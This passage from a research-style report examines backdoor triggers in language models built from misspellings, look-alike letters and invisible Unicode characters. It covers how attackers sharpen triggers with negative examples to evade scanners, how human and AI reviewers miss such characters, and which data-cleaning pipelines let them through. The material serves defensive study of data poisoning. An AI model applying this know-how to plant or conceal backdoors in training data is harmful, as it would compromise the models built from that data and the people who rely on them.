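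An approximate trigger is therefore enough to expose a backdoor, as Microsoft stresses in its summary of the work. But the scanner needs access to the model's weights and works best when the backdoor produces a fixed output. Both triggers in these experiments were visible strings of several tokens, so extending the results to misspellings and invisible characters is an inference.

Other studies also report backdoors that activate without the exact trigger. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) describes triggers that still work when the attacker replaces some of their tokens or puts long stretches of text between them. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the trained trigger also led backdoored models to answer harmful requests, and that the trigger's position hardly mattered. But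 in Li, Liu and colleagues' translation model, the position of the look-alike letters mattered a great deal.

*Patronus* (2025) describes a search that found unintended triggers in several backdoored models. It suggests that training on multiple triggers together may have created the extra ones.

Some backdoors do not activate on inputs that merely resemble the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a model whose trigger is a prompt that expresses an obsession with a fictional franchise. The researchers generated 512 texts from the model without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. That text asked for the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, and it would not have activated the backdoor because it lacks the obsessive tone. This result also casts doubt on the scanner's first step for triggers that depend on meaning, although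 Bullwinkel and colleagues used many more sampling settings.

### Training the model to ignore near misses

An attacker can make a trigger more specific by adding negative examples, which contain something close to the trigger but keep the correct answer. For "actnig", these could be reviews with "actign" or "acitng" and their original labels. This adds a third sum to the training objective from the first section:

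Σ over negative examples of ℓ(M(x with near miss), y)

Here y is still the correct answer. Suppose an attacker adds near misses to 150 negative and 150 positive film reviews. A model that labels every review with a misspelling as positive gets the 150 negative ones wrong, which adds about 690 to the total loss, at 4.6 each. A model that responds only to "actnig" gets all 300 right and adds about 3, so training favours the more specific rule.

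Yang and colleagues use this method with triggers made of several words. The backdoor should activate only when all the words are present, so their negative examples contain all but one of the words. They insert these incomplete sets into both positive and negative reviews. If the sets appeared only in positive reviews, they would become a new trigger for "positive".

Yang and colleagues also update only the embeddings of the trigger words, so that the backdoor depends on the words and not on where they appear. They report a much lower false triggered rate (FTR) than that of earlier attacks, and a comparable success rate.

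Other attacks also reduce accidental activation by requiring a trigger with several separate parts. *Lethe* (2025) describes one such attack, CBA, which spreads trigger tokens across different parts of a prompt and activates only when all of them are present.

Developers can use a related method, inoculation prompting, to contain an unwanted trait in their training data. They train the model on this data with an instruction that asks for the trait, so that the trait is tied to the instruction. The instruction then works much like a trigger. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don’t Inoculate Everything* adds safe examples under other prompts to narrow the range of prompts that produce the trait. A pool of safe examples equal to 5% of the data was enough when repeated until it made up 25%. This suggests that an attacker might not need many different negative examples either, although a misspelling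 is a very different trigger from an instruction.

Negative examples have several drawbacks for the attacker, including the additional data they require. In Yang and colleagues' scheme, a trigger of n words has n incomplete versions, and the attacker adds each one to reviews with both labels. If the labels are equally common and the attacker samples the same share of reviews each time, there are 2n negative examples for every poisoned one, or six for a three-word trigger. This matters little to an attacker who trains the model, but one who plants text on websites has to get all of it into the training data, and an inspector has more altered examples to find. However, the negative examples have correct labels, so each one looks like an ordinary typo.

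There are also many near misses. Deleting, inserting or replacing one letter of "actnig", or swapping two neighbouring letters, gives 337 different strings, including the correct spelling. Covering them all would take many poisoned examples, so the attacker has to rely on the model to generalize from a few of the strings.

With a whole-word vocabulary, negative examples can destroy the backdoor. The model receives [UNK] for both "actnig" and "actign", so the negative examples contradict the poisoned ones. With 300 poisoned reviews and 150 negative examples containing near misses, at most 300 / 450, or 67%, of the reviews containing [UNK] are poisoned.

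A more specific trigger is more fragile, because a small change to the input, such as a spelling correction, is more likely to disable it. But specificity can help an attacker avoid detection. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger, and their scanner would then have to recover the trigger more exactly.

### Look-alike and invisible characters in ordinary text

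Anyone who types can produce a misspelling, but someone who writes English on an ordinary keyboard cannot easily type a Cyrillic а or a zero-width space. These characters usually come from other languages, from software or from text that someone has copied. How often they activate a backdoor again depends on the rule that the model has learned:

| What the model responds to | Ordinary input that would activate it |
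|---|---|
| Any Cyrillic letter | Everything written in Russian, Ukrainian or Bulgarian |
| A Cyrillic letter in an otherwise Latin word | A typing error by someone who switches keyboard layouts, or a pasted spam message |
| One particular word with one Cyrillic letter | The same word with the same substitution, from the same sources |
| Any zero-width joiner | Many emoji, and some text in Indian languages |
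| A zero-width space between two Latin letters | Text copied from a page that uses it to mark possible line breaks |

A typing slip can mix scripts within a word. On the standard Russian keyboard layout, the Cyrillic с is on the same key as the Latin c, so a bilingual typist who forgets to switch layouts for a single letter produces a look-alike without noticing. The same slip wouldn't produce the Cyrillic а, which is on a different key from the Latin a. Spammers also use look-alikes to get past filters, and a user who pastes a suspicious message into a chatbot to ask about it passes them on to the model.

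Emoji are a common source of invisible characters. A family or profession emoji often consists of several simpler ones linked by zero-width joiners, and many emoji include a variation selector that requests the colour version. The flags of England, Scotland and Wales contain tag characters. A backdoor that responded to any of these characters would activate on everyday chat messages. Emoji would not normally activate a backdoor that required the character to appear between two Latin letters.

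An accidental trigger can survive copying for longer if it is invisible. A writer or a spell checker may correct "actnig", but a zero-width space can pass unnoticed through several documents before someone pastes it into a prompt.

False activations from these characters would also be less evenly distributed than those from typing errors. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's inputs are in Persian and 80% of those contain a zero-width non-joiner. A backdoor triggered by this character would activate on 0.8% of all inputs but on most of the Persian ones. A test that uses only English prompts would miss this problem.

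## What human readers and reviewers notice

A person who checks training data sees only the glyphs that a program draws on the screen. Many fonts use the same glyph for the Latin a and the Cyrillic а, so their pixels are identical and a reviewer can't tell them apart by eye. The program draws nothing for a zero-width space and puts the next letter where it would have been without it.

What readers notice depends on the font and the software. Wei and colleagues used a look-alike character in their document marks only if it looked identical to the original letter in both Arial and Consolas, two default browser fonts. The two characters may still look different in another font.

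*Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) describes a similar check for invisible characters, in which only 130 of 235 control and format characters had no visible effect when displayed in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file. Some of the others have a glyph, such as the Arabic number sign, and some change the layout, such as the right-to-left override, which reverses the direction of the text after it. The researchers warn that some of the 130 may still show up in certain browsers or editors.

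### When the disguise fails

If a font lacks a character, the program usually takes the glyph from another font, and the letter may look slightly bolder or taller than its neighbours. If no font has it, the reader may see an empty box. A substituted letter is easier to spot in a monospaced editor, because a different width pushes the rest of the line out of alignment.

Spell checkers and searches can also reveal altered text. A spell checker compares stored characters, so it may underline "аcting" although the word looks correct. A search for "acting" may skip a word that is visible on the screen. *Embarrassingly Simple Text Watermarks* (Sato, Takezawa and colleagues, 2023) gives two sentences that look alike on the screen, but one uses ordinary spaces and the other uses a rarer kind. A one-line program tells them apart. Some search functions ignore invisible characters, however, so a successful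 search doesn't prove that a word has none.

The cursor can also reveal an invisible character. In many programs, moving past a zero-width space takes an extra press of the arrow key that doesn't move the cursor. Programs often treat a zero-width joiner as part of the preceding character, so it needs no extra press. Some editors flag unusual characters. But a worker who labels reviews in a web form doesn't edit or search the text, and would get few of these clues.

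### Crowd workers and the meaning of a text

Chen and colleagues asked ten workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to compare 700 altered texts with their originals. All the altered texts had fooled the researchers' models, and there were 100 for each of seven kinds of trigger. The workers gave a pair 2 points if both texts had the same meaning, 1 if the change in meaning was acceptable and 0 if it was significant, for a total of 7,000 ratings.

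Invisible characters had the highest average of the seven, 81.8% higher than misspellings. The maximum is 2, so misspellings averaged at most 1.10 (2 / 1.818).

That is surprisingly low, because a typo rarely changes what a sentence means. Some of the random edits may have produced a different word, as when "not" becomes "knot", or the workers may have deducted points because the text looked wrong.

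Rating whether two texts mean the same doesn't measure whether a reader notices tampering. A worker who spots "buut" and understands it as "but" could reasonably give the top rating. For the invisible characters, the workers saw the same text twice, so their ratings mainly confirm that the browser didn't display the characters. The workers also had the original for comparison, which someone inspecting a poisoned dataset does not have.

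Chen and colleagues conclude that people detect triggers most easily at the start of a text and least easily in the middle. This conclusion also rests on ratings of meaning, which are only indirect evidence of detection.

### Look-alike letters in domain names

Research on deceptive web addresses tests perception more directly. Attackers register a domain name that contains a look-alike letter and hope that people mistake it for a well-known site's address.

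Suzuki, Chiba and colleagues (2019), in *ShamFinder*, drew about 52,000 characters as black-and-white images of 32 by 32 pixels, using the font GNU Unifont. They measured the difference between two characters by counting the pixels that do not match:

Δ = Σ over all pixels of |I₁ − I₂|

Here I₁ and I₂ are the values of the same pixel in the two images, either 0 or 1. The researchers then asked Mechanical Turk workers to rate pairs of characters from 1 ("very distinct") to 5 ("very confusing"). The mean rating fell from 3.57 for pairs that differed in four pixels to 2.57 for pairs that differed in five, and the median fell from 4 to 2. With only 20 pairs at each distance, a few unusual pairs may have exaggerated this drop, but it suggests that small differences in shape matter when people compare letters side by side.

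The workers also rated 30 pairs from the Unicode Consortium's confusables table. The median rating was 4 ("confusing"), but workers often rated some substitutes for "u" and "y" as very distinct. Li, Liu and colleagues chose their look-alikes at random from this table, so a careful reader would probably have spotted some of them.

These ratings don't show how often someone would notice a look-alike while reading. The workers saw both letters together and knew they had to compare them, while a reader sees only one, inside a word. All the drawings also came from a single font.

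In *Human Factors in Homograph Attack Recognition*, Thao, Sawaya and colleagues (2019) showed 18 domain names to 2,067 internet users in Japan. The participants decided whether each name was safe and gave a reason, so the researchers could separate recognition from guessing.

| Domain names | Judged unsafe | Judged unsafe for a valid reason |
|---|---|---|
| 3 fakes that look identical to the real name | 31–63% | 0% |
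| 1 fake that looks almost identical | 63% | 0.19% |
| 7 fakes with a visible difference | 69–92% | 8–23% |
| 7 genuine names | 68–94% | Not applicable |

Participants distrusted genuine names about as often as visible fakes, so the middle column mostly reflects general suspicion. The figures in the last column may be too low, because Thao and colleagues did not count vague reasons such as "I have a feeling that", and some participants who gave them may have seen a difference they could not describe. This does not apply to the identical names, which had no visible difference.

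People with more security knowledge were better at recognizing the visible fakes, but a degree or job in computing made no clear difference. Only 8% of participants pointed out the error in "goole.co.jp", a plain misspelling.

To help users spot look-alikes, browsers display some suspicious domain names in an encoded form that begins with "xn--", as Chromium's *Internationalized Domain Names (IDN) in Google Chrome* explains. *Assessing Browser-level Defense against IDN-based Phishing* (Hu, Jan and colleagues, 2021) found gaps in the rules of all seven browsers tested, and the fakes that got through were still highly deceptive to users. Ordinary text, such as a film review in a dataset, has no such protection.

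### How often readers miss misspellings

In *Not all grammar errors are equally noticed*, Søby, Ishkhanyan and Kristensen (2023) asked 211 Danish high school students to underline every error they noticed while reading for comprehension. The students tended to overlook the kinds of grammar error that high school students often make. Those who said language errors annoyed them found more errors overall.

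Participants in *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults* missed 39% of errors in spelling, grammar and meaning, even though they were looking for them. When the errors were already marked, they failed to correct only 7%, so most of the difficulty lies in finding errors.

A second reading may not help reviewers catch errors much. *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior* reviews contradictory experiments on familiar texts. In some, people who had already read a passage proofread it faster and more accurately, but in another they were more likely to miss errors.

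The kind of misspelling also matters. Søby and colleagues cite earlier research in which typos such as "toujousr" for the French "toujours" (always) attracted more attention than misspellings that sound right, such as "essentiellemment" with an extra m. "Actnig" is the more conspicuous kind. An attacker could choose a misspelling that sounds right, but people tend to make such errors more often, so accidental activation would be more likely.

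A data inspector also has to come across a poisoned example in the first place. Suppose that 0.3% of comments contain a misspelled trigger, and that an inspector reads 500 of them and misses 39% of errors. The probability of noticing at least one trigger is

1 − (1 − 0.003 × 0.61)^500 ≈ 60%

Even then, the inspector has little reason to suspect this typo among the ordinary ones. A wrong label is a better clue and is equally visible whether the trigger is a misspelling, a look-alike or an invisible character. However, clean-label attacks have no wrong labels.

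### Language models as reviewers

A language model receives tokens instead of glyphs, so it may be able to detect characters that people cannot see. Hellmeier tested this in *Security and Detectability Analysis of Unicode Text Watermarking Methods* (December 2025) with ten ways of hiding a message in a text. Three insert zero-width characters, three replace letters with look-alikes (two of these also change the spaces), and four use only unusual or additional spaces, tabs and line breaks.

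Hellmeier hid the words "Secret Message" in a passage of Lorem ipsum filler text and gave it to six models with three prompts. The first asked only whether the text contained a watermark, yes or no. The second named the method and asked the model to extract the message. The third also included the method's source code. The yes-or-no test used 11 texts, including the unaltered passage.

| Model | Correct yes-or-no answers | Full message, given the method's name | Full message, given the source code |
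|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11 of 11 | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 of 11 | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10 of 11 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | Fewer than 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Fewer than 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Teuken 7B | 2 of 11 | 0 of 10 | Prompt too long for the model |

One of Gemini's five successes with the source code was an answer in lower case. Some partial successes may have been guesses, since "secret" is an obvious word to expect in a hidden message. Claude answered seven times with "Hello" or "Hello World", a standard sample text in programming.

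The yes-or-no answers matter most to a data inspector, who can discard a suspicious example without decoding it. All six models detected StegCloak, which inserts zero-width characters. Only GPT-5 and Gemini detected Innamark, which replaces ordinary spaces with similar-looking ones.

The test was easier than finding a backdoor trigger, because hiding a 14-character message usually takes many altered characters, while a trigger may consist of only one. The models were also told in the prompt what to look for. A model asked only to check a dataset's quality might not mention an odd code point.

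Hellmeier used one passage and ran each test once, so a repeat could give different results. All six models correctly answered "no" for the unaltered passage, but one clean text is not enough to estimate the false alarm rate. A model that wrongly flags half of all clean texts would still have an even chance of passing. False alarms matter in practice because ordinary text contains emoji joiners and unusual spaces.

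Models may also differ in which characters they detect. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models are better at decoding messages in zero-width characters, while Anthropic's are better with tag characters.

### Which triggers each reviewer is likely to miss

The studies support the following expectations for people and language models. Those for the two simpler programs follow from how the programs work.

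| Reviewer | Likely to miss |
|---|---|
| Someone reading for content | Invisible characters, identical look-alikes and many misspellings |
| A proofreader | Invisible characters, identical look-alikes and perhaps four in ten misspellings |
| A spell checker | Misspellings that form another real word, and invisible characters if the program ignores them |
| A language model asked about hidden characters | Unusual spaces, if the model is weak, and possibly a single altered character |
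| A program that lists unusual code points | All misspellings made from ordinary letters |

The program that lists code points is the most dependable of these reviewers for look-alike and invisible characters, since it doesn't rely on appearance or a model's judgement. In a multilingual dataset, it would have to look for suspicious combinations, such as Cyrillic and Latin letters in one word, or it would flag every Russian sentence. Together, the program and a spell checker mainly miss edits that turn one real word into another, such as "book" to "boom", which only someone who follows the meaning of the sentence is likely to question.

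## What published corpus-cleaning pipelines remove

A language model first trains on a large collection of general text, called pretraining data, much of it from web pages. These collections are too large for people to proofread. The non-English web text in *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) alone contains 5 billion documents. Developers therefore clean the data with a series of programs, called a pipeline, and an attacker's altered characters have to get through all of them.

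The table shows what the usual cleaning stages do to three versions of a hypothetical 500-word film article on an attacker's website. One version contains the misspelling "actnig", another has three Cyrillic look-alike letters, and the third has ten invisible characters in a row. Entries marked "Documented" are based on a test or a pipeline's own description, and the others are inferred from how the stage works.

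| Stage | One misspelling | Three look-alike letters | Ten invisible characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | Stays (inferred) | Stay (inferred) | Stay in the page source (documented), but the extraction program may delete them (inferred) |
| Language identification | Almost no effect (inferred) | Little effect on a long page (inferred) | Little effect on a long page (inferred) |
| Quality rules | Page passes (inferred) | Page passes (inferred) | Page passes (inferred) |
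| Perplexity or classifier filter | Slightly lower score (inferred) | Slightly lower score (inferred) | Lower score possible (documented) |
| Deduplication | Only one copy of a repeated page stays (documented) | Same | Same |
| Character normalization | No change (inferred) | Removes styled letters at most, not the Cyrillic а (documented) | Depends on the list of deleted characters (documented) |
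| Tokenization | Usually several short tokens (documented) | Unusual tokens or [UNK] (documented) | Deleted, [UNK] or unusual tokens (documented) |

The order varies. Some pipelines normalize characters first, while FineWeb2 repairs them near the end.

### Text extraction

A web crawler saves a page's source code, and an extraction program picks out the main text. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* tested whether websites preserve invisible characters up to this point. The researchers put 130 of them into posts and documents on Wikipedia, GitHub, Reddit and LinkedIn, and recovered all 130 from each site. Reddit and LinkedIn returned many of them in escaped form, as written codes that still identify the characters.

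PDF files preserve far fewer of the 130 characters. When a PDF was created with one common Python library and read with another, 20 characters survived in the font DejaVu Sans and only 2 in Helvetica. Copying the text from a PDF viewer preserved between none and all of the 20, depending on the viewer.

FineWeb2 and its English predecessor, FineWeb, extract text with a program called Trafilatura. Extraction programs can drop non-printing characters, which would remove an invisible trigger before the later stages. A developer could check this by running a page that contains such a trigger through the version of Trafilatura in use.

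### Language identification and quality rules

A language identifier gives each document a label and a confidence score. Penedo and colleagues explain that most pipelines use simple models based on short character sequences, because more advanced ones are too slow. FineWeb keeps a page as English if the score is at least 0.65. FineWeb2 starts from the pages that fail this test, about 60% of the total, and sets a separate threshold for each language:

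threshold = max(0.3, min(0.9, median score − standard deviation of the scores))

A single letter belongs to at most five different five-character sequences. Three Cyrillic letters therefore change at most 15 of the roughly 3,000 sequences in the film article, or 0.5%, which should barely change the score. In a 60-character comment, the same three letters could change about a quarter of the sequences. A comment that loses its English label this way may still be kept, because it joins the material for FineWeb2, where a second identifier either assigns it to another language or labels it as noise.

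Quality rules remove pages that are obviously not normal prose. *The Nordic Pile* (Öhman, Verlinden and colleagues, 2023) lists 16 such rules for a 1.2-terabyte collection of text in four Nordic languages and English. At least 80% of a document's words must contain a letter, the average word must have between 2 and 10 characters, and at least 10% of the words must be stop words, such as "the" and "of". All three versions of the film article pass these rules, because a Cyrillic а still counts as a letter and ten invisible characters in one word add only 0.02 to the average word length.

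These rules can even help an attacker, because they remove a lot of other text:

poison rate after filtering = poison rate before × (share of poisoned pages kept / share of all pages kept)

If a pipeline keeps 40% of all pages but 80% of the attacker's, because the attacker's are well written and in the right language, the share of poisoned pages doubles.

### Perplexity and classifier filters

CCNet, a 2020 pipeline, discarded low-quality pages using perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, using the same loss as in training. According to Öhman and colleagues, CCNet scores each page with a small language model trained on Wikipedia, so text unlike Wikipedia gets a high perplexity.

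The effect of an altered word on perplexity depends on how much ordinary text surrounds it. Suppose an ordinary token has a loss of 5 and a strange token 15. The table shows the increase in perplexity from replacing one ordinary token with a strange one, and from adding ten strange tokens.

| Text | One strange token | Ten additional strange tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 2% | 22% |
| 50 tokens | 22% | More than 400% |

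A perplexity filter would thus rarely reject the film article because of one misspelling, but it could easily reject a short comment with ten invisible characters. The researchers who tested the 130 characters also note that some pipelines may give text with invisible characters a lower quality score and exclude it. Excluding the text protects the model as well as deleting the characters would, although nobody designed the filter for this.

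Scoring paragraphs separately makes small alterations more noticeable. Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2026) do this in *Institutional Books — Enriched Text*, a cleaned collection of 983,003 scanned volumes from Harvard Library. They score each paragraph by how many bits per byte a small language model needs to encode it, a measure closely related to perplexity. One of the dataset's fields omits the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring tenths of the paragraphs.

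A classifier filter scores a page on a quality such as educational value, and one altered word is unlikely to change that score. If the classifier is built on BERT, it may not receive the invisible characters, because BERT's cleaning step deletes most of them. The page would then get the same score as a clean copy, but the stored text would still contain the trigger.

### Deduplication

Web crawls contain many copies of the same text, and pipelines are designed to keep only one. The simplest method gives each document a hash, a short code that changes if even one character does, and removes any document whose hash has already appeared. This misses a copy with a single altered letter, so most pipelines also check for near-duplicates.

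FineWeb2 does this with MinHash, which computes a set of numbers from a document's five-word sequences. It divides the numbers into 14 groups of eight, and two documents match if all eight numbers agree in at least one group. If s is the number of sequences that both documents contain, divided by the number that occur in at least one of them, then

probability of a match = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

This is about 5% when s is 50%, 77% when s is 75%, and more than 99.9% when s is 90%.

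If an attacker copies a 500-word article and alters one word, 5 of its 496 five-word sequences change. The two versions then share 491 of 501 distinct sequences, so their similarity s is 98% and the pipeline will almost certainly match them. It keeps one document from each group of matches, which may well be the clean original.

The same calculation shows why deduplication doesn't remove a trigger that occurs in many different documents. If 250 different film reviews each contain "actnig", the words around it differ, so the trigger may not give any two reviews a five-word sequence in common. The pipeline compares whole documents, and the trigger is a tiny part of each one, so all 250 reviews stay.

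Deduplication can remove a repeated output more easily than a repeated trigger. C4, an influential English dataset from 2020, used what Lowry-Duda and colleagues call chunk-based deduplication, which compares passages instead of whole documents. If every poisoned page ended with the same long passage that the attacker wanted the model to produce, this method could delete all but one copy. A short output, or one that varies from page to page, would probably survive.

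The number of copies of a page that end up in the training data also depends on whether the pipeline removes duplicates within each crawl or across all crawls. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes deduplicating each web crawl separately, so a poisoned page that stays online for ten crawls could appear ten times. FineWeb2 removes duplicates across all crawls in a language but records how many there were. Hugging Face's *FineWeb 2* suggests using this number to repeat popular documents, because this improved models for some languages. With its suggested weights, a document with 5 to 99 copies appears five times, and one with 100 to 999 appears eight times. Documents with at least 1,000 copies appear only once, because they are assumed to be of lower quality. An attacker who posts the same page 100 times could therefore get eight copies into the training data instead of one.

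### Normalizing a copy and normalizing the stored text

A pipeline can normalize characters in the text it stores, in a temporary copy it uses to compare documents, or in both. The Institutional Books pipeline does both, with different rules for each.

Lowry-Duda and colleagues apply NFC to the stored text, delete the zero-width space (U+200B) and the byte order mark (U+FEFF), and convert unusual spaces to ordinary ones. They keep the zero-width joiner and non-joiner, which carry meaning in Arabic, Persian and Indian scripts. They also make a temporary copy, which they clean much more aggressively, including with NFKC. They use this copy to find duplicate pages and passages and to rejoin words hyphenated at the end of a line, then discard it.

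A pipeline may apply NFKC only to temporary copies of pages, which it compares to find duplicates. If two pages are identical except that one spells "acting" with the wide letter "ａ", their normalized copies match and the pipeline removes one of the pages. If it keeps the page with the wide letter, that letter stays in the dataset, because NFKC never changed the stored text. A pipeline described as using NFKC may therefore still leave styled letters in the training data.

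The reason for this caution is that NFKC can destroy information. In an example from the documentation of the ftfy library, described below, "10³" becomes "103".

The Nordic Pile normalizes the stored text before any other step. It removes non-printing characters, turns every kind of space into a standard one, and applies NFC. It computes hashes afterwards, so a clean page and a copy that differed only by a removed invisible character have the same hash. Exact deduplication then removes one of them, and the remaining page doesn't contain the trigger.

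Öhman and colleagues remove "non-printing" characters, giving soft hyphens and non-breaking spaces as examples. The term could also cover zero-width spaces and tag characters, but its definition varies between programs, so confirming this requires checking the pipeline's code.

Neither of these pipelines removes the Cyrillic а from its stored text. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (Nemecek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counts the look-alikes that could replace each character in ordinary text, including styled and wide versions. English averages about 27 interchangeable forms per character. NFC normalization removes almost none of them, while the styled forms that NFKC removes make up most of the alternatives in English.

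### What ftfy changes

Many encoding errors on the web occur when a program reads UTF-8 text as if it were in an older encoding, which turns a curly apostrophe, for example, into three odd symbols. The Python library ftfy ("fixes text for you") repairs such errors, and its standard function also makes several other changes.

According to ftfy's *“Fixer” functions*, the library deletes most ASCII control characters, six obsolete Arabic formatting characters (U+206A to U+206F), three annotation marks, the object replacement character and the byte order mark. It keeps joiners and direction marks because they affect how text looks, and tag characters because the Welsh flag emoji uses them. The zero-width space is on neither list, and the default steps probably don't remove it.

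By default, ftfy also applies NFC, replaces wide Latin letters and ligatures such as "ﬁ" with ordinary letters, and straightens curly quotation marks. Developers can switch off each change separately. NVIDIA's *unicode reformatter*, which runs ftfy as part of a larger cleaning system, doesn't normalize text or replace wide letters and ligatures unless the user turns those steps on. These defaults don't show which settings NVIDIA used for its own web dataset, Nemotron-CC.

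| Character | ftfy's defaults | NVIDIA's defaults | Stored text in Institutional Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyrillic а | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| Wide ａ | Changes to a | Keeps | Keeps |
| Mathematical letters | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| Zero-width space | Keeps | Keeps | Deletes |
| Zero-width joiner and non-joiner | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| Tag characters | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| Byte order mark | Deletes | Deletes | Deletes |

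Before version 4.0, ftfy applied NFKC by default, which would have removed Li, Liu and colleagues' trigger of three mathematical letters from the training data. The current default would leave it in.

### The pipelines compared

Most papers on pretraining data give little detail about individual characters, so *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* rebuilt six open pipelines, using the original code where possible and the published descriptions elsewhere. The researchers inserted their 130 invisible characters into a sentence, first one type at a time and then in combination, and ran the results through each pipeline.

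Five of the six pipelines removed none of the characters. The sixth, used for the Pile, a mixed English dataset from 2020, removed seven (U+206A to U+206F and the byte order mark). All seven are on ftfy's deletion list, so the Pile may have used ftfy or a similar rule.

The first six rows of the table come from this test, and the other three from the developers' own descriptions.

| Pipeline | Invisible characters removed | Would a zero-width space survive? |
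|---|---|---|
| C4 (2020) | 0 of 130 | Yes |
| CCNet (2020) | 0 of 130 | Yes |
| The Pile (2020) | 7 of 130 | Yes |
| RedPajama (2024) | 0 of 130 | Yes |
| Dolma (2024) | 0 of 130 | Yes |
| FineWeb (2024) | 0 of 130 | Yes, if it survives extraction |
| The Nordic Pile (2023) | "Non-printing" characters | Probably not |
| FineWeb2 (2025) | Depends on ftfy's settings | Probably, if it survives extraction |
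| Institutional Books (2026) | Zero-width space and byte order mark | No |

The test used a reconstruction, which can differ from the program that produced the published dataset, and later releases of Dolma or FineWeb may use different rules. The test also started from a sentence rather than a complete web page, so it is weak evidence about extraction. The researchers could have checked the result by searching the published datasets for the characters.

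FineWeb2 is hard to classify because Hugging Face says only that it used ftfy to fix encoding issues. With its default settings, ftfy would have deleted the same seven characters that were removed from the Pile, but its function for repairing encoding errors would have left them in if used alone.

A pipeline may also process some parts of a corpus differently. The Nordic Pile's code in languages such as Python and JavaScript went through little quality filtering and no deduplication. An attacker could exploit such an exception by hiding a trigger in a code comment, although the pipeline's character normalization might still remove it.

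Institutional Books deletes zero-width spaces because text-recognition programs sometimes insert them by mistake. The same step would disarm Conti and colleagues' backdoored text-recognition system if its invisible character were a zero-width space, but not if it were a joiner. The first version of the collection contains the uncleaned text, so developers who downloaded it don't have this protection. Lowry-Duda and colleagues mention three language models trained on the collection, which supplied 97.7% of the training text for one of them.

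None of these pipelines includes a spell checker among its described steps, and misspellings contain no unusual characters. A misspelling such as "Actnig" therefore stays in the text unless a filter removes the whole page.

### Fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller and often come from a company's own records, a contractor or a public collection of labelled examples. A developer who downloads 30,000 labelled comments doesn't need to extract text from web pages and probably knows what language the comments are in. Filters that separate prose from web junk are little use for short questions and answers. Developers may therefore skip most of the stages above, including the character normalization that came with them.

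An attacker also needs fewer examples to reach a given poison rate in a smaller dataset. Forty poisoned documents are 4% of a set of 1,000, but less than a millionth of one percent of FineWeb2.

Cleaning the pretraining data does not protect against poisoning during fine-tuning. Even if the Institutional Books pipeline has removed every zero-width space from a model's pretraining text, a poisoned fine-tuning set can still introduce the character, and its rarity would then help the attacker.

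The file format can affect whether invisible characters stay in the text. A company that fine-tunes a recruitment model on résumés will probably receive many of them as PDFs, and extracting the text would remove most invisible characters. Résumés pasted into a web form would be more likely to keep them.

### How common unusual characters are

A trigger's frequency in real corpora matters because clean text that contains the trigger works against the attacker. A developer can count a misspelling with an ordinary word search, but must count code points to measure look-alike and invisible characters.

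Di Cristofaro (2025) shows in *Data interference* that standard software for analysing text collections can misreport which characters a collection contains. He gave three programs a file with 8,160 different characters, made up of Latin letters, their styled versions and common symbols. AntConc listed only 2,000 of them, and LancsBox X listed 7,272. The third program changed some styled letters to ordinary ones before counting. A survey that relied on these word lists would miss many unusual characters or count them as something else.

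He also collected a year of Instagram posts from 13 fashion brands, totaling a little over 200,000 words and symbols. The only characters from non-Latin scripts were 98 Chinese and Japanese characters and 6 occurrences of one Braille character, possibly the blank one, which looks like a space. The posts apparently contained no Cyrillic or Greek look-alikes. Decorative letters, which some people use for emphasis, would not appear in this count because Unicode doesn't assign them to a non-Latin script.

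This sample is too small and specialized to represent the web. Even if it were random, finding no look-alikes in 200,000 words would only suggest a rate below about one in 67,000, which would still allow up to about 15 million in a corpus of a trillion words. There seems to be no published count for a complete pretraining corpus, although anyone with enough storage could make one for the open datasets.

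### What developers do not disclose

Lowry-Duda and colleagues point out that even companies that publish their models' weights reveal little about the training data. They give Llama, Mistral, Gemma, GLM and Kimi as examples. Outsiders can inspect the tokenizers of such models but not the cleaning steps that came before them.

To judge whether a particular trigger could have reached one of these models, you would need to know which characters the developer deleted, which form of normalization it used, and whether it normalized the stored text or only a temporary copy. You would also need to know whether the developer treated web pages, program code and fine-tuning data the same way. A general statement that the developer "filtered and deduplicated" the data doesn't include these details.

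A model's output occasionally gives evidence of how its training text was cleaned. Nemecek and colleagues recount that in April 2025 an education company, Rumi, found narrow no-break spaces (U+202F) in long answers from OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI called them a side effect of training. The Institutional Books pipeline turns every unusual space into an ordinary one, which would have removed this character, so at least some of OpenAI's training data probably did not go through such a step.

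## Training runs on generative language models

Altered characters that survive a cleaning pipeline are a tiny part of the training text. Wei and colleagues tested whether a model memorizes them, using look-alike letters as a "data watermark" that marks a publisher's documents. Unlike WASA, their method doesn't change the model or its training, so the publisher has no more control than an attacker who posts text on a website.

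### Watermarks made of look-alike letters

The method uses 28 substitutes, mostly Cyrillic or Greek, for upper-case and lower-case Latin letters. In the "global" version, the publisher randomly decides whether to use each substitute and applies the same choices throughout all its documents. This allows 2²⁸, or about 268 million, different watermarks.

In the "word-level" version, the publisher makes separate random choices for each word. "Have" might get a Cyrillic а wherever it occurs, while "dream" keeps its Latin one. A collection of 256 documents contains roughly 118,000 different words averaging 2.5 replaceable letters each, so the watermark consists of about 295,000 independent choices.

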